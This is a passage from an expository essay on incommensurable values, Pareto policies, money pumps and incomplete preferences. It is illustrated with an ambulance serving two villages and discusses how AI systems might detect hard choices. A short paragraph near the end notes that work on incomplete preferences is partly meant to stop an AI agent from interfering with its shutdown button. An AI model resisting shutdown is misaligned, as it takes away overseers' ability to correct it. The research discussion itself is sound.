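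He illustrates this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. Someone who has drawn a black ball will say even, for the same reason. So if both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white balls and should believe that the total is even, although both gave a reasonable answer. If the two had heard each other's answers, they would have reached the same conclusion as the observer.

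### Policies that settle bets

Sharing information does not end every disagreement, and people who still disagree can each expect to gain from a bet. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a Pareto-optimal policy has to take this into account. He considers two people who share a machine and know each other's beliefs but still disagree. Each judges policies by his own probabilities. A policy can be Pareto-optimal for them only if there are starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that, after any series of observations $o$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

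$$w_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability person $i$ assigned in advance to those observations, given the machine's earlier actions, and $\mathbb{E}_i[U_i\mid o,a]$ is the utility person $i$ expects from action $a$ by his own beliefs. As observations come in, the machine gives more weight to the interests of whoever predicted those observations better.

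In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the robot splits the cake, both get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$, so both prefer this policy.

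With equal starting weights of 0.5, a red cake changes the weights to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, while splitting it scores 10. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights let both Alice and Bob expect 27. Apart from ties, a robot with fixed weights either always splits the cake or always gives it to the same person.

Small disagreements can add up. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and Alice always gives red a probability of 60% while Bob gives it 40%. After one red cake, Alice's interests count 1.5 times as much as Bob's, and the robot still splits the cake. If the next cake is also red, her interests count 2.25 times as much and she gets all of it, because the robot stops splitting once one person's interests count more than twice as much as the other's. After five red cakes in a row, Alice's interests count about 7.6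 times as much as Bob's.

The best argument that this policy is fair is that Alice and Bob both consent to it. Neither hides anything from the other, both choose the policy in advance, and each expects to do worse without it. But predicting a colour correctly doesn't make anyone need cake more. Their agreement is also spurious in Mongin's sense, since it depends on their expecting different colours. Whatever the colour, the policy gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while splitting the cake gives both 20. A planner who knew the colour would split the cake whether he cared about equality or only about the total. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle implies that he should also split it when he doesn't know the colour.

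Two adults can reasonably make such a bet over a cake, but that does not justify imposing one on people who never agreed to it. If an ambulance service gave priority to whichever village had better predicted the month's accidents, patients in the other village would wait longer because of a forecast they may have had no part in.

Critch does not claim that Pareto optimality makes an agreement acceptable, and he warns that people may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs or their alternatives to an agreement. He wants nations to find it attractive to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. Critch and Russell add that this kind of contract could lead to more successful negotiations only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. For example, once the cake turns out to be red, Bob has the same motive as Benjamin to ask for another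 try.

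## Incommensurable options and how they differ from undominated ones

Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Most planners in the examples so far have had a formula that fixes how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another, but people often have no such formula. After careful thought, a planner may judge that neither A nor B is better and still refuse to call them equally good, because he knows of no correct rate of exchange between the two villages' claims.

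Philosophers also apply the word to values. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, just as no unit measures both height and weight. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that choosing between such values can still be easy. There may be no common unit for the enjoyment of watching television and of falling in love, but few people would struggle to say which they would rather have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (not the Chang who answered Kaplow and Shavell) points out that even if pleasure is the only value, two pleasures may be incommensurable because pleasures may differ in quality as well as quantity.

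Whether two options are incommensurable depends on the respect in which they are compared. Policy A serves the first village better than policy B, so the two can be incommensurable only by a broader standard, such as overall moral goodness.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that incommensurable options exist has forerunners in the 1950s. Joseph Raz gave it a well-known form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using the example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

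1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the improved legal career would be better than the musical one. Step 3 denies this.
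5. The original careers are therefore not equally good. By step 1 neither is better, so they are incommensurable.

The same reasoning applies to the villages. Suppose a planner judges that neither A nor B is better. Raising A's vector from (10, 1) to (10.2, 1) improves the policy, since the ambulance then reaches one more patient in time every five months. If the improved policy still isn't better than B, then A and B were not equally good.

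Steps 1 and 3 are open to dispute. One career may be better even though the chooser cannot see that it is. Philosophers disagree about what explains the judgement that neither option is better.

### Rival explanations

On the ignorance view, one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and the chooser can't tell which. Ruth Chang replies, as Goodman sets out, with a case where only the chooser's own taste matters. The chooser has tried both the apple pie and the lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie but doesn't make it tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on how the desserts taste to her, so it is hard to say what she could be ignorant of. This is a serious problem for the ignorance view but doesn't settle the matter, because people can be unsure about close comparisons between their own experiences, such as which of two headaches was worse.

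Raz thought that such options are incomparable. On this view, neither career is better, they are not equally good, and nothing more can be said about how their values compare. He also thought that some relationships depend on a belief in incomparability. People are usually indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz held that a person willing to compare companionship with money is not capable of companionship.

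Ruth Chang's objection to incomparability starts from Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang argues that one small difference of a single kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

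In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) asks whether Chang's argument is a sorites, like the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. A parallel argument would start from the claim that one small difference can't turn a sculptor who is less creative than Mozart into one who isn't. Working back along the series to Michelangelo, we would have to conclude that he is less creative than Mozart too. Chang has to reject this parallel argument while keeping her own, so she needs to explain why a small change can't make two things incomparable when it can make "less creative" stop applying.

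John Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the musical one, even though one of the three holds. This view accounts for the small-improvement cases without adding a fourth relation, which is the main reason for doubting that parity is needed.

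Broome goes further and argues that incommensurability cannot exist alongside vagueness. Suppose A and B are incommensurable and we improve A little by little until it is better than B. If the comparison is vague, there should be a stage where B is definitely not better than A but it is unclear whether A is better than B. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", A is better in any such case, so this stage cannot exist. Since he thinks the vagueness of such comparisons is undeniable, he gives up incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle.

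Another objection starts from Ruth Chang's observation, in *Human in the Loop!*, that when a concept is vague, we may sharpen it arbitrarily to settle a borderline case. A club for bald men, for example, can draw the line wherever it likes. But if the ambulance service chose A by announcing a new definition of "better", the second village could fairly say that this had not answered its complaint. A defender of Broome can reply that a vague boundary calls for more care when lives depend on it, but must then explain what that care should be directed at if no fact about the policies is missing.

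In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) define value relations in terms of preferences. One option is better than another if every permissible preference ordering ranks it higher, where a preference is permissible unless people ought not to have it. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ties them. If permissible orderings rank them differently, they are incommensurable. This often happens when options do well by different criteria and there is more than one admissible way to weigh the criteria.

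On this account, incommensurability comes in degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, and find no answer. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin than over Bach, and easier still to favour him over Schumann, while he was clearly a greater genius than Salieri. They call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible orderings rank it higher.

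Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue from language that words such as "better" and "taller" never leave a pair unranked. In reply, Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine a society where ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. One cousin would then stand neither higher than, lower than nor equal to another, though nothing about the ranking would be vague. The example proves that a comparison can have gaps without vagueness, but it does not prove that moral comparisons have such gaps.

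The account's weak point is its reliance on a list of permissible orderings. To establish that A and B are incommensurable, a planner must already know that it is permissible to prefer either. Someone who thinks the second village has the stronger claim will deny that anyone may prefer A, and the definition gives no way to settle that dispute.

In population ethics, an argument of Parfit's starts with a population of excellent lives and moves step by step to a vast population of lives barely worth living, where each step looks like an improvement. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some steps lead only to something almost better, and that a series of such steps can end in something worse. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) consider this proposal a step forward, but argue that avoiding Parfit's conclusion this way has serious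 drawbacks.

### Undominated options may be ranked, equal or incommensurable

Under all of these explanations, incommensurability is different from a lack of dominance. Wang illustrates the difference with two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. Neither dominates the other, since the first has more apples and the second has more oranges. How they compare overall depends on the consumer. The scores in the table are in oranges and use invented exchange rates.

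| What an apple is worth to the consumer | 3 apples, 4 oranges | 1 apple, 7 oranges | How the bundles compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 oranges | 10 | 9 | the first is better |
| 1.5 oranges | 8.5 | 8.5 | equally good |
| 1 orange | 7 | 8 | the second is better |
| anything from 1 to 2 oranges, with no rate more correct than another | 7 to 10 | 8 to 9 | incommensurable |

If half an orange is added to the first bundle, the consumer in the second row now prefers that bundle, by 9 to 8.5. But for the consumer in the last row, it is still worse at a rate of one orange and better at a rate of two. The Pareto test gives the same result in every row, before and after the addition.

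Another difference is that incommensurability holds between two options, while whether an option is undominated depends on all the other available options. A and D could be incommensurable for a planner who is as willing to give the villages very uneven weights as even ones, but D would still be off the Pareto front because C dominates it. If one option dominates another on a complete list of objectives, and more of each is always better, the two cannot be incommensurable.

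A Pareto front therefore does not show that the choice among its members is morally open. Policy A is on the front even when a policy with the vector (9.9, 9) is available, and very few people would find the two hard to compare.

### Maximal and optimal choice

When some policies are incommensurable, there may be no policy that is at least as good as all the others. To explain what a planner may do in that case, Amartya Sen distinguishes between optimal and maximal options in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). An option $x$ from a set $S$ is optimal if it is at least as good as every option in $S$, and maximal if no option in $S$ is better than $x$.

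If the ranking is complete, so that every pair of options is either ordered or tied, a maximal option is also optimal. If the ranking has gaps, a maximal option may not be optimal. Suppose policies A and B are incommensurable, and both are better than all other available policies. Both are then maximal, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other.

A planner who insisted on an optimal policy could then not justify any policy. If he therefore kept the ambulance in its garage, the resulting vector would be (0, 0), which is worse than any policy in the table. Sen holds that a justified choice need only be maximal, so the planner may choose either A or B.

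A policy can thus be permissible even when no policy is best. If the planner chooses A, the residents of the second village can regret his choice and ask him to show that A and B really are incommensurable, but they can't say that he passed over a better policy.

Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the maximal ones when dominance is the only ranking. This doesn't make all of them permissible, because a moral ranking usually orders many pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Sen's rule permits a planner to choose any policy that no other beats, but only after he has made every moral comparison he can.

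Ruth Chang disputes Sen's rule because she holds that a rational choice must rest on some positive relation between the options. Parity would be enough, but if two options were truly incomparable, neither choice would be rationally justified. Sen's rule may also leave people worse off over a series of choices, even if each choice is reasonable by itself.

### Goodman and Chang on machines

Goodman argues that hard choices set a limit on what machines can decide. He follows Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) in defining a hard choice as one between options that are on a par. A system that learns from data needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Two numbers are either equal or one is greater. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good, so no objective function can represent them correctly.

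He adds that watching people choose will not solve the problem. According to Chang, when existing reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. If so, part of what people value does not exist until they choose, and a program can't infer it from their earlier choices.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must treat men and women fairly. He cites a survey of more than twenty definitions of fairness, and a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common conditions generally can't all hold at once. He concludes that some definitions are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. He thinks it would be unconscionable to leave that commitment to a machine.

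The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If no definition meets all three conditions, each may do better than its rivals in some way. One could still be better overall, just as preventing the Holocaust is better than having a piece of cake. Goodman would need a small-improvement argument about the definitions themselves. His argument about numbers also applies only to systems that use a single objective function. A program that stores several functions can leave two options unranked when the functions disagree.

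Ruth Chang is more willing to let machines choose, but she wants engineers to build machines that recognise hard choices and stop to let a person decide. She distinguishes hard choices, in which the options are on a par, from cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. A machine may toss a coin in those other cases, but the fact that options are on a par never makes a coin toss permissible.

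Wang agrees that hard choices matter but thinks neither Goodman nor Chang examines the relevant technology closely enough. Goodman considers only two kinds of machine learning, and he published before ChatGPT, so he does not discuss language models that can explain at length why a choice is hard. Chang assumes that a machine must recognise hard choices if it is to choose on our behalf, although people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. Both also define hard choices by a person's reasons, and Wang doubts that this definition applies to machines that do not respond to reasons.

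Wang's complaint that neither offers a constructive proposal is fair to Goodman, but less so to Chang. Chang proposes that the machine wait for a person, though this leaves open how the machine would know when to wait. Waiting also works badly when there is no time. For example, a car that handed control to its passenger at every hard choice would be dangerous.

### The identification problem

In a paper for the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, Wang separates two problems. One, the identification problem, is that current AI agents can't tell incommensurable options from equal or clearly ranked ones. Software that maximises a weighted sum always finds a winner or a tie. Software that computes a Pareto front only lists the undominated options, and no later step recovers that distinction.

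Measuring how undecided a program is also doesn't show whether its options are incommensurable, because a program that gives two actions a probability of 50% each may be uncertain about the results or may rate the actions equally. Wang argues that language models have the same problem, because a model that calls a choice hard is predicting text about the choice instead of weighing objectives of its own. For someone whose flights the model has booked, that matters less than whether it could reliably have warned him that the choice was hard.

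The first of three consequences Wang describes is that there may be no correct weights to build into a machine. Even if all ethicists were certain that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness are acceptable, a machine with one fixed set of weights would misrepresent their view.

Data about people's choices can also mislead. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and talked himself into a preference, but the data would record the same choice in each case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly criticizes the data developers use to align AI systems, because the people who provide it generally have to state a preference and cannot answer that the options are incomparable.

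The third consequence is a loss of trust. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If the student had found the choice easy, Wang says, we would think something was wrong with him, and we may feel the same about a machine. This consequence is the weakest of the three, since unease is not evidence that a machine chooses badly.

### An ensemble of scorers

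As a possible solution, Wang suggests giving the machine several scoring functions with slightly different weights. Wang borrows the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to the members of a jury. If all the functions score the same option highest, the machine ranks it first. If they all score the options equally, the machine treats them as equal. If the functions produce different rankings, it reports a hard choice.

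For the ambulance, leave M out and admit every weight $w$ for the first village from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to the second. These are the scores at three of those weights:

| Policy | $w=0.4$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 1) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| A improved to (10.2, 1) | 4.68 | 5.6 | 6.52 |
| B (1, 10) | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| C (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

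The scorers disagree about whether A or B is better, and they still disagree after A improves, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. The improvement raises the share of weights that favour A over B from 50% to about 53%. If each village has twelve emergencies a month, even reaching all twelve in the first village would not make every scorer favour A, because a scorer with a weight of 0.4 on the first village would give (12, 1) a score of 5.4, which is lower than its score for B.

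All the scorers rank A above D, so the machine would report a clear preference for A. But D scores higher than A whenever $w$ is below one third, so admitting a weight of 0.3 would turn the clear preference into a hard choice. Admitting a scorer that multiplies the village scores, or one that gives enough credit for kept promises, would do the same. The clear preference for A therefore depends on someone's decision about which scorers to admit.

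No weighted sum can rank C first, so no scorer does. Yet C beats A at a weight of 0.4 and B at 0.6, so no single policy beats it with every scorer. By Sen's rule, C is therefore maximal and permissible. A stricter rule might require at least one scorer to rank a policy first, which would exclude C. If the weights ranged only from 0.45 to 0.55, every scorer would rank A and B above C, so both rules would exclude it. Wang's sketch reports that the choice is hard but does not specify which rule to use.

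The ensemble also probably can't distinguish incommensurability from ignorance or vagueness. Wang contrasts the ensemble with robust optimisation, which uses a range of weights because the correct ones are unknown, whereas the ensemble assumes that no single set is correct. But both could use the same weights. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that a defender of vagueness could use their model too, by reading each ordering as one way of making "better" precise. A split among the scorers would look the same whether its cause was ignorance, vagueness or several permissible preferences. People would have to decide which it was before deciding whether the machine should gather more information, toss a coin or ask someone.

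Wang presents the ensemble as a concept, without testing whether it is technically feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single scorer.

### The resolution problem

Identifying a hard choice does not resolve it. Wang defines resolution as moving from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without new information. Sartre's student could have tossed a coin, but he would still have had no preference. If he had instead thought about what mattered to him and come to prefer fighting, he would have resolved the choice and also changed as a person.

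Wang calls the machine's inability to do this the resolution problem. Some programs can modify their own reward functions, but only through procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang takes it as a fact, without claiming to prove it, that no current system can revise its aims as freely as a person can. But parents and schools also shape how people revise their aims, often on purpose, which makes the contrast less clear. Wang grants that people's surroundings influence them, but replies that people don't usually revise their aims for the sake of a higher authority.

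Even if machines could resolve hard choices, it might be unwise to let them. A system that can change its aims may come to pursue ones that its users reject, and its decisions may become harder to explain. People may also want to keep certain choices between values for themselves. However, Wang notes that choosing at random partly relieves the chooser of responsibility. Most philosophers doubt that an AI agent could ever be answerable for a hard choice, but if it could, it would have to resolve the choice rather than pick arbitrarily. Wang leaves open which of these considerations matter more.

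The answer may differ from case to case. An ambulance service that sets its policy once a month has time to consult the people of both villages about A and B, but a car about to overtake a cyclist must follow what its designers decided beforehand.

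## Sequences of choices when the ranking is incomplete

Sen's rule lets a planner choose any option that no other option beats. If he applies it to one decision at a time, he can end up with a result that a different sequence of choices would have beaten on every objective. Suppose that in each of two weeks the ambulance service picks one of three rotas, which give the villages (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) timely arrivals. None of the three dominates another, so the rule permits picking (1, 1) twice, for a total of (2, 2). Picking (3, 0) in one week and (0, 3) in the other gives (3, 3). This is a two-week version of White's example, in which alternating between two lopsided actions dominates repeating the even one.

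Of the nine possible sequences, only (1, 1) twice is dominated. Here, a sequence that includes a dominated rota is always dominated itself, because the service could replace that rota with a better one and leave the other week unchanged. Discarding dominated options week by week therefore never removes an undominated policy, but it doesn't remove every dominated one.

Inconsistent trade-offs can also leave both villages worse off. Suppose the options are (1, 0) or (0, 3) in the first week and (3, 0) or (0, 1) in the second. A planner who picks (1, 0) and then (0, 1) gets a total of (1, 1), when the other two options would have given (3, 3). His first choice makes sense only if an arrival in the first village is worth at least three in the second, and his second choice only if it is worth at most a third of an arrival in the second. A planner who used the same positive weights in both weeks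 could not make this mistake, because the options with the highest weighted scores each week also have the highest weighted total.

To prevent the problem, the planner has to rank the totals across both weeks. A complete ranking of each week's options is not enough. For example, if he ranks the three rotas by how well the worse-served village does, his ranking is complete, but he would still pick (1, 1) in both weeks.

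### A money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something they could have kept for free. Incomplete rankings seem to make money pumps possible. The policies here are new, but the figures are again timely arrivals per month.

1. The service runs a policy with the vector (6, 4).
2. Someone offers to replace it with (3, 7). The second village would gain three arrivals and the first would lose three. The planner has no rate of exchange between the villages and ranks neither policy above the other, so he may accept.
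3. Someone then offers to replace (3, 7) with (5, 4). Again he ranks neither above the other, so he may accept.
4. The service now has (5, 4), which is worse for the first village than (6, 4) and no better for the second.

If a planner used fixed positive weights and accepted only policies that scored at least as high as his current one, he could not take all these steps, because (5, 4) always scores below (6, 4).

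In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He concedes that this first pump does not reliably exploit anyone, because the planner may also refuse the second swap and keep (3, 7). But if the planner knows both offers in advance and accepts both, his choices are irrational as a sequence, and Gustafsson asks which choice is at fault.

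His answer depends on three assumptions. The first is that if a sequence of choices is irrational, but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. The second is that a choice should depend only on the options that are still open. The third is that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person will actually do later. By the time the planner swaps (3, 7) for (5, 4), the option (6, 4) is no longer available, so that swap is not irrational. Giving up (6, 4) must therefore be the irrational choice, and by the third assumption it is irrational even if the planner would then have stopped at (3, 7).

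Gustafsson concludes that someone with incomplete preferences should take precautions. He should not make a choice that might rationally leave him with something worse than the alternative and can't leave him with anything he prefers to it. This protects him from the first pump, but exposes him to another, in which the service starts with (6, 4) and gets up to four offers:

| Offer | If the planner accepts | If he refuses |
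|---|---|---|
| 1 | he gets (5, 4) and the offers end | he gets offer 2 |
| 2 | he gets (4, 4) and the offers end | he gets offer 3 |
| 3 | he gets (3, 7) and the offers end | he gets offer 4 |
| 4 | he gets (3, 6) | he keeps (6, 4) |

The planner reasons backwards from offer 4, where he might choose either policy because he ranks neither above the other. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks (3, 6), which is worse than (3, 7), and can't lead to anything he prefers to (3, 7), so he would accept offer 3. At offer 2 he would then be choosing between (4, 4) and (3, 7), and might take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks (4, 4), which is worse than (5, 4), and can't lead to anything he prefers to (5, 4). So he accepts (5, 4) at once, although he could have kept (6, 4) by refusing every offer.

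This result is stronger than the first pump because the planner's own caution forces him to take the loss. Gustafsson adds that a ranking can be complete before anyone has compared every pair of options, just as a calculator can work out sums it has not stored.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to preferences, so two policies could still be incommensurable in value. The planner could meet Gustafsson's demand by adopting one permissible ranking and keeping to it. He would avoid the money pump, but he would still owe the villages a reason for adopting that ranking instead of another.

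### Choosing a whole plan

The simplest reply is to compare complete plans at the start. In the first pump, the possible plans end with (6, 4), (3, 7) or (5, 4). Since (5, 4) is worse than (6, 4), the planner rules it out and follows one of the other two plans. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, describes this strategy as looking at the whole tree of choices, picking an end point that involves no exploitation, and sticking to the plan that leads there.

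Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that rationality requires complete preferences and proposes Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing without them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen develops a version for sequences of choices. It is meant to ensure that nobody can force the agent into a sure loss, and that the agent never willingly accepts one or passes up a sure gain. Only the second requirement rules out the first pump, because nothing there forces the planner to accept.

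But the planner also needs a reason to keep to his plan. Gustafsson considers the proposal that people should follow their plans unless they prefer not to. Suppose the planner has refused three offers, intending to keep (6, 4), and now faces offer 4. He never preferred the plan ending with (6, 4) to the one ending with (3, 6). The only thing wrong with ending at (3, 6) was that he could have had (3, 7), which is no longer available. Gustafsson therefore sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan at this point.

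### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. A person with incomplete preferences could make it a rule to refuse any option worse than one he has already turned down. After giving up (6, 4), he would refuse (5, 4). After refusing (3, 7), he would also refuse (3, 6), so he could safely turn down all four offers in the second pump.

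The rule has to compare whole plans, as Petersen's does. Suppose a planner picks (1, 1) in the first week when he could have picked (3, 0) or (0, 3). Since (1, 1) is not worse than either, a rule that compared single rotas would let him pick it again in the second week, for a total of (2, 2). A rule that compares totals forbids this, because he could have reached (3, 3) by picking (3, 0) one week and (0, 3) the other.

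The drawback is that options that are no longer available still affect what an agent may do. Two services might face the same choice between (3, 7) and (5, 4), but the one that used to have (6, 4) must keep (3, 7), while the other may switch. Gustafsson regards the lost option as a sunk cost and thinks it is irrational to care about it for its own sake.

This drawback is small when the planner would otherwise choose arbitrarily, because the rule never makes him take an option he thinks worse than one still available. It is larger when other people have an interest in the choice. After one week of (1, 1), the remaining totals are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2). The rule excludes (2, 2), the only equal one, because (3, 3) was once possible. Residents of the village that ends up with one arrival could reasonably ask why a missed opportunity should count against them. The rule also needs a limit on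 how far back to look, just as Machina's mother needed one for past coin tosses.

Petersen and Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes partly from AI safety. An AI agent with no preference about when people shut it down might have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader objects that an agent which picks a plan and sticks to it behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same choice again from the start, so its behaviour does not reveal a complete ranking. That is true, but a service that settled on (3, 7) and kept to it for ten years would still treat the first village just as it would have if it had ranked the second village's claims higher all along.

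### Accepting that picking can leave one worse off

Others think such sequences are less of a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Raz's example of two careers, in which someone moves from music to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and finally pays to return to the original. One reply is that a person who keeps switching misunderstands what makes a career worthwhile, since success depends on commitment. That reply explains little about ambulances, because a patient benefits from a timely arrival whether or not the service is committed to its current policy.

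John Broome holds that choosing law over music is also choosing law over any lesser career in music. The chooser can later change his mind, provided he disowns the earlier choice. He may then end up worse off than he could have been, but Broome denies that this is always irrational. Only someone who endorses both choices at the same time is in a puzzling position.

Broome's view fits genuine changes of mind. A planner who replaced (6, 4) with (3, 7) might later decide that he had done the first village an injustice, and (5, 4) might be the best remedy left. But in Broome's example, the person who changed his mind bears the loss. Here the first village permanently loses one timely arrival a month, although its residents made neither choice. Even if the planner was not irrational, the residents can complain that he was careless with something that belonged to them.

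### When chance hides the prizes

Incomplete rankings can also make a single choice under uncertainty difficult. In *Take the Sugar*, Hare (2010) adds chance to small-improvement cases like Raz's. Suppose a coin toss has determined which of two prizes is in which of two closed boxes, and one box also contains a dollar. Hare asks whether someone who can't rank the prizes should take the box with the dollar.

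In the ambulance version, the planner can't rank A and B, and adding 0.2 of an arrival a month to either policy makes no difference to that. He has to choose between two options before he sees how the coin landed:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain option | (10, 1) | (1, 10) | (5.5, 5.5) |
| Sweetened option | (1, 10.2) | (10.2, 1) | (5.6, 5.6) |

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, set out two conflicting principles. Stochastic Dominance requires people to prefer a gamble that offers better outcomes with the same probabilities, regardless of which coin results produce them. The sweetened option gives an even chance of an improved A and an improved B, so the planner must prefer it. Under Statewise Maximality, a planner need not prefer one gamble to another if he would not prefer its outcome on either heads or tails. On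 heads he can't rank (10, 1) and (1, 10.2), and on tails he can't rank (1, 10) and (10.2, 1), so he may choose the plain option.

One argument for Statewise Maximality is that the planner knows he would have no preference if he could see the coin, so he may as well have none now. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also appealed to full information in their argument about Adam and Bill, although they assumed a complete ranking. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people should not adopt every attitude they would have with full information. For example, someone who can't see the coin should be indifferent between a gamble that pays an extra dollar on heads and one that pays it on tails, even though a fully informed person would prefer one of them.

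They also argue that the reasons behind the outcomes favour the sweetened option. Suppose the prizes are a better-paid career in law and a more fulfilling career as a poet, and the sweetening is an extra dollar of salary. Both gambles give the same chance of fulfilment, but the sweetened one has higher average pay. This argument is good for anyone who values money and fulfilment separately, but less good for a planner who cares how arrivals are distributed within each month, because the average for each village then leaves out something that matters.

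Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use a related conflict to argue against incomparability itself. They show that, given some background assumptions, incomparability brings a weak form of the ex ante Pareto principle into conflict with the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Francis and Gustafsson reject this principle about lotteries. They compare a guaranteed job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday with a gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with five. The guaranteed job is better on both counts than the gamble's average of $150,000 and 30 days, yet someone might prefer it to neither of the gamble's outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have reached little agreement about Hare's case.

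### Judging the policy or the act

Now suppose the planner takes the sweetened option but may switch once he sees the coin. On heads he has (1, 10.2) and may switch to (10, 1). On tails he has (10.2, 1) and may switch to (1, 10). If his policy is to switch in both cases, the results are the same as the plain option's, and each village's average falls from 5.6 to 5.5. Yet whichever way the coin lands, he makes only one switch, and his ranking permits it. The loss appears only when one considers both cases together.

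Some moral standards can be applied to each act separately. If a promise to a waiting patient is strictly binding, a policy that breaks it is impermissible, whatever the policy does later. Judgements about shares have to consider the whole policy. A week of (3, 0) may look unfair to the second village, but it could be one week of a two-week policy that gives each village three arrivals. A planner who insisted on equality every week would leave them with two each.

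Judging the whole policy makes sense only if someone will carry it out. Suppose the planner chooses (3, 0) this week, and next week his successor will choose (0, 3) with probability $q$ and (3, 0) otherwise. The second village then expects $3q$ arrivals over the two weeks. It would get two if (1, 1) were chosen both times, so it expects to do better only if $q$ is above two thirds. If the planner knows his successor favours the first village, he can't defend (3, 0) by pointing out that it belongs to a good policy.

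### Policies that remember what each village received

A policy is stationary if it gives each action the same probability whenever the process is in a given state. White's example showed that non-stationary policies can dominate stationary ones. Deschamps and colleagues' delivery truck is another example. They score a policy by the number of deliveries to the client who gets fewer. A truck that always acts the same way keeps serving one client and scores zero, but one whose choice depends on past deliveries can serve whichever client has received fewer.

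The reason is in the scoring function. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be what the villages have received so far and $\mathbf{q}$ what they will receive from now on. With a weighted sum, $\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}$, so the past adds the same amount to every option and can't affect the choice. With a non-linear function, it can. Suppose one week remains and the planner wants the lower of the two totals to be as high as possible:

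| Received so far | Best rota for the last week | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

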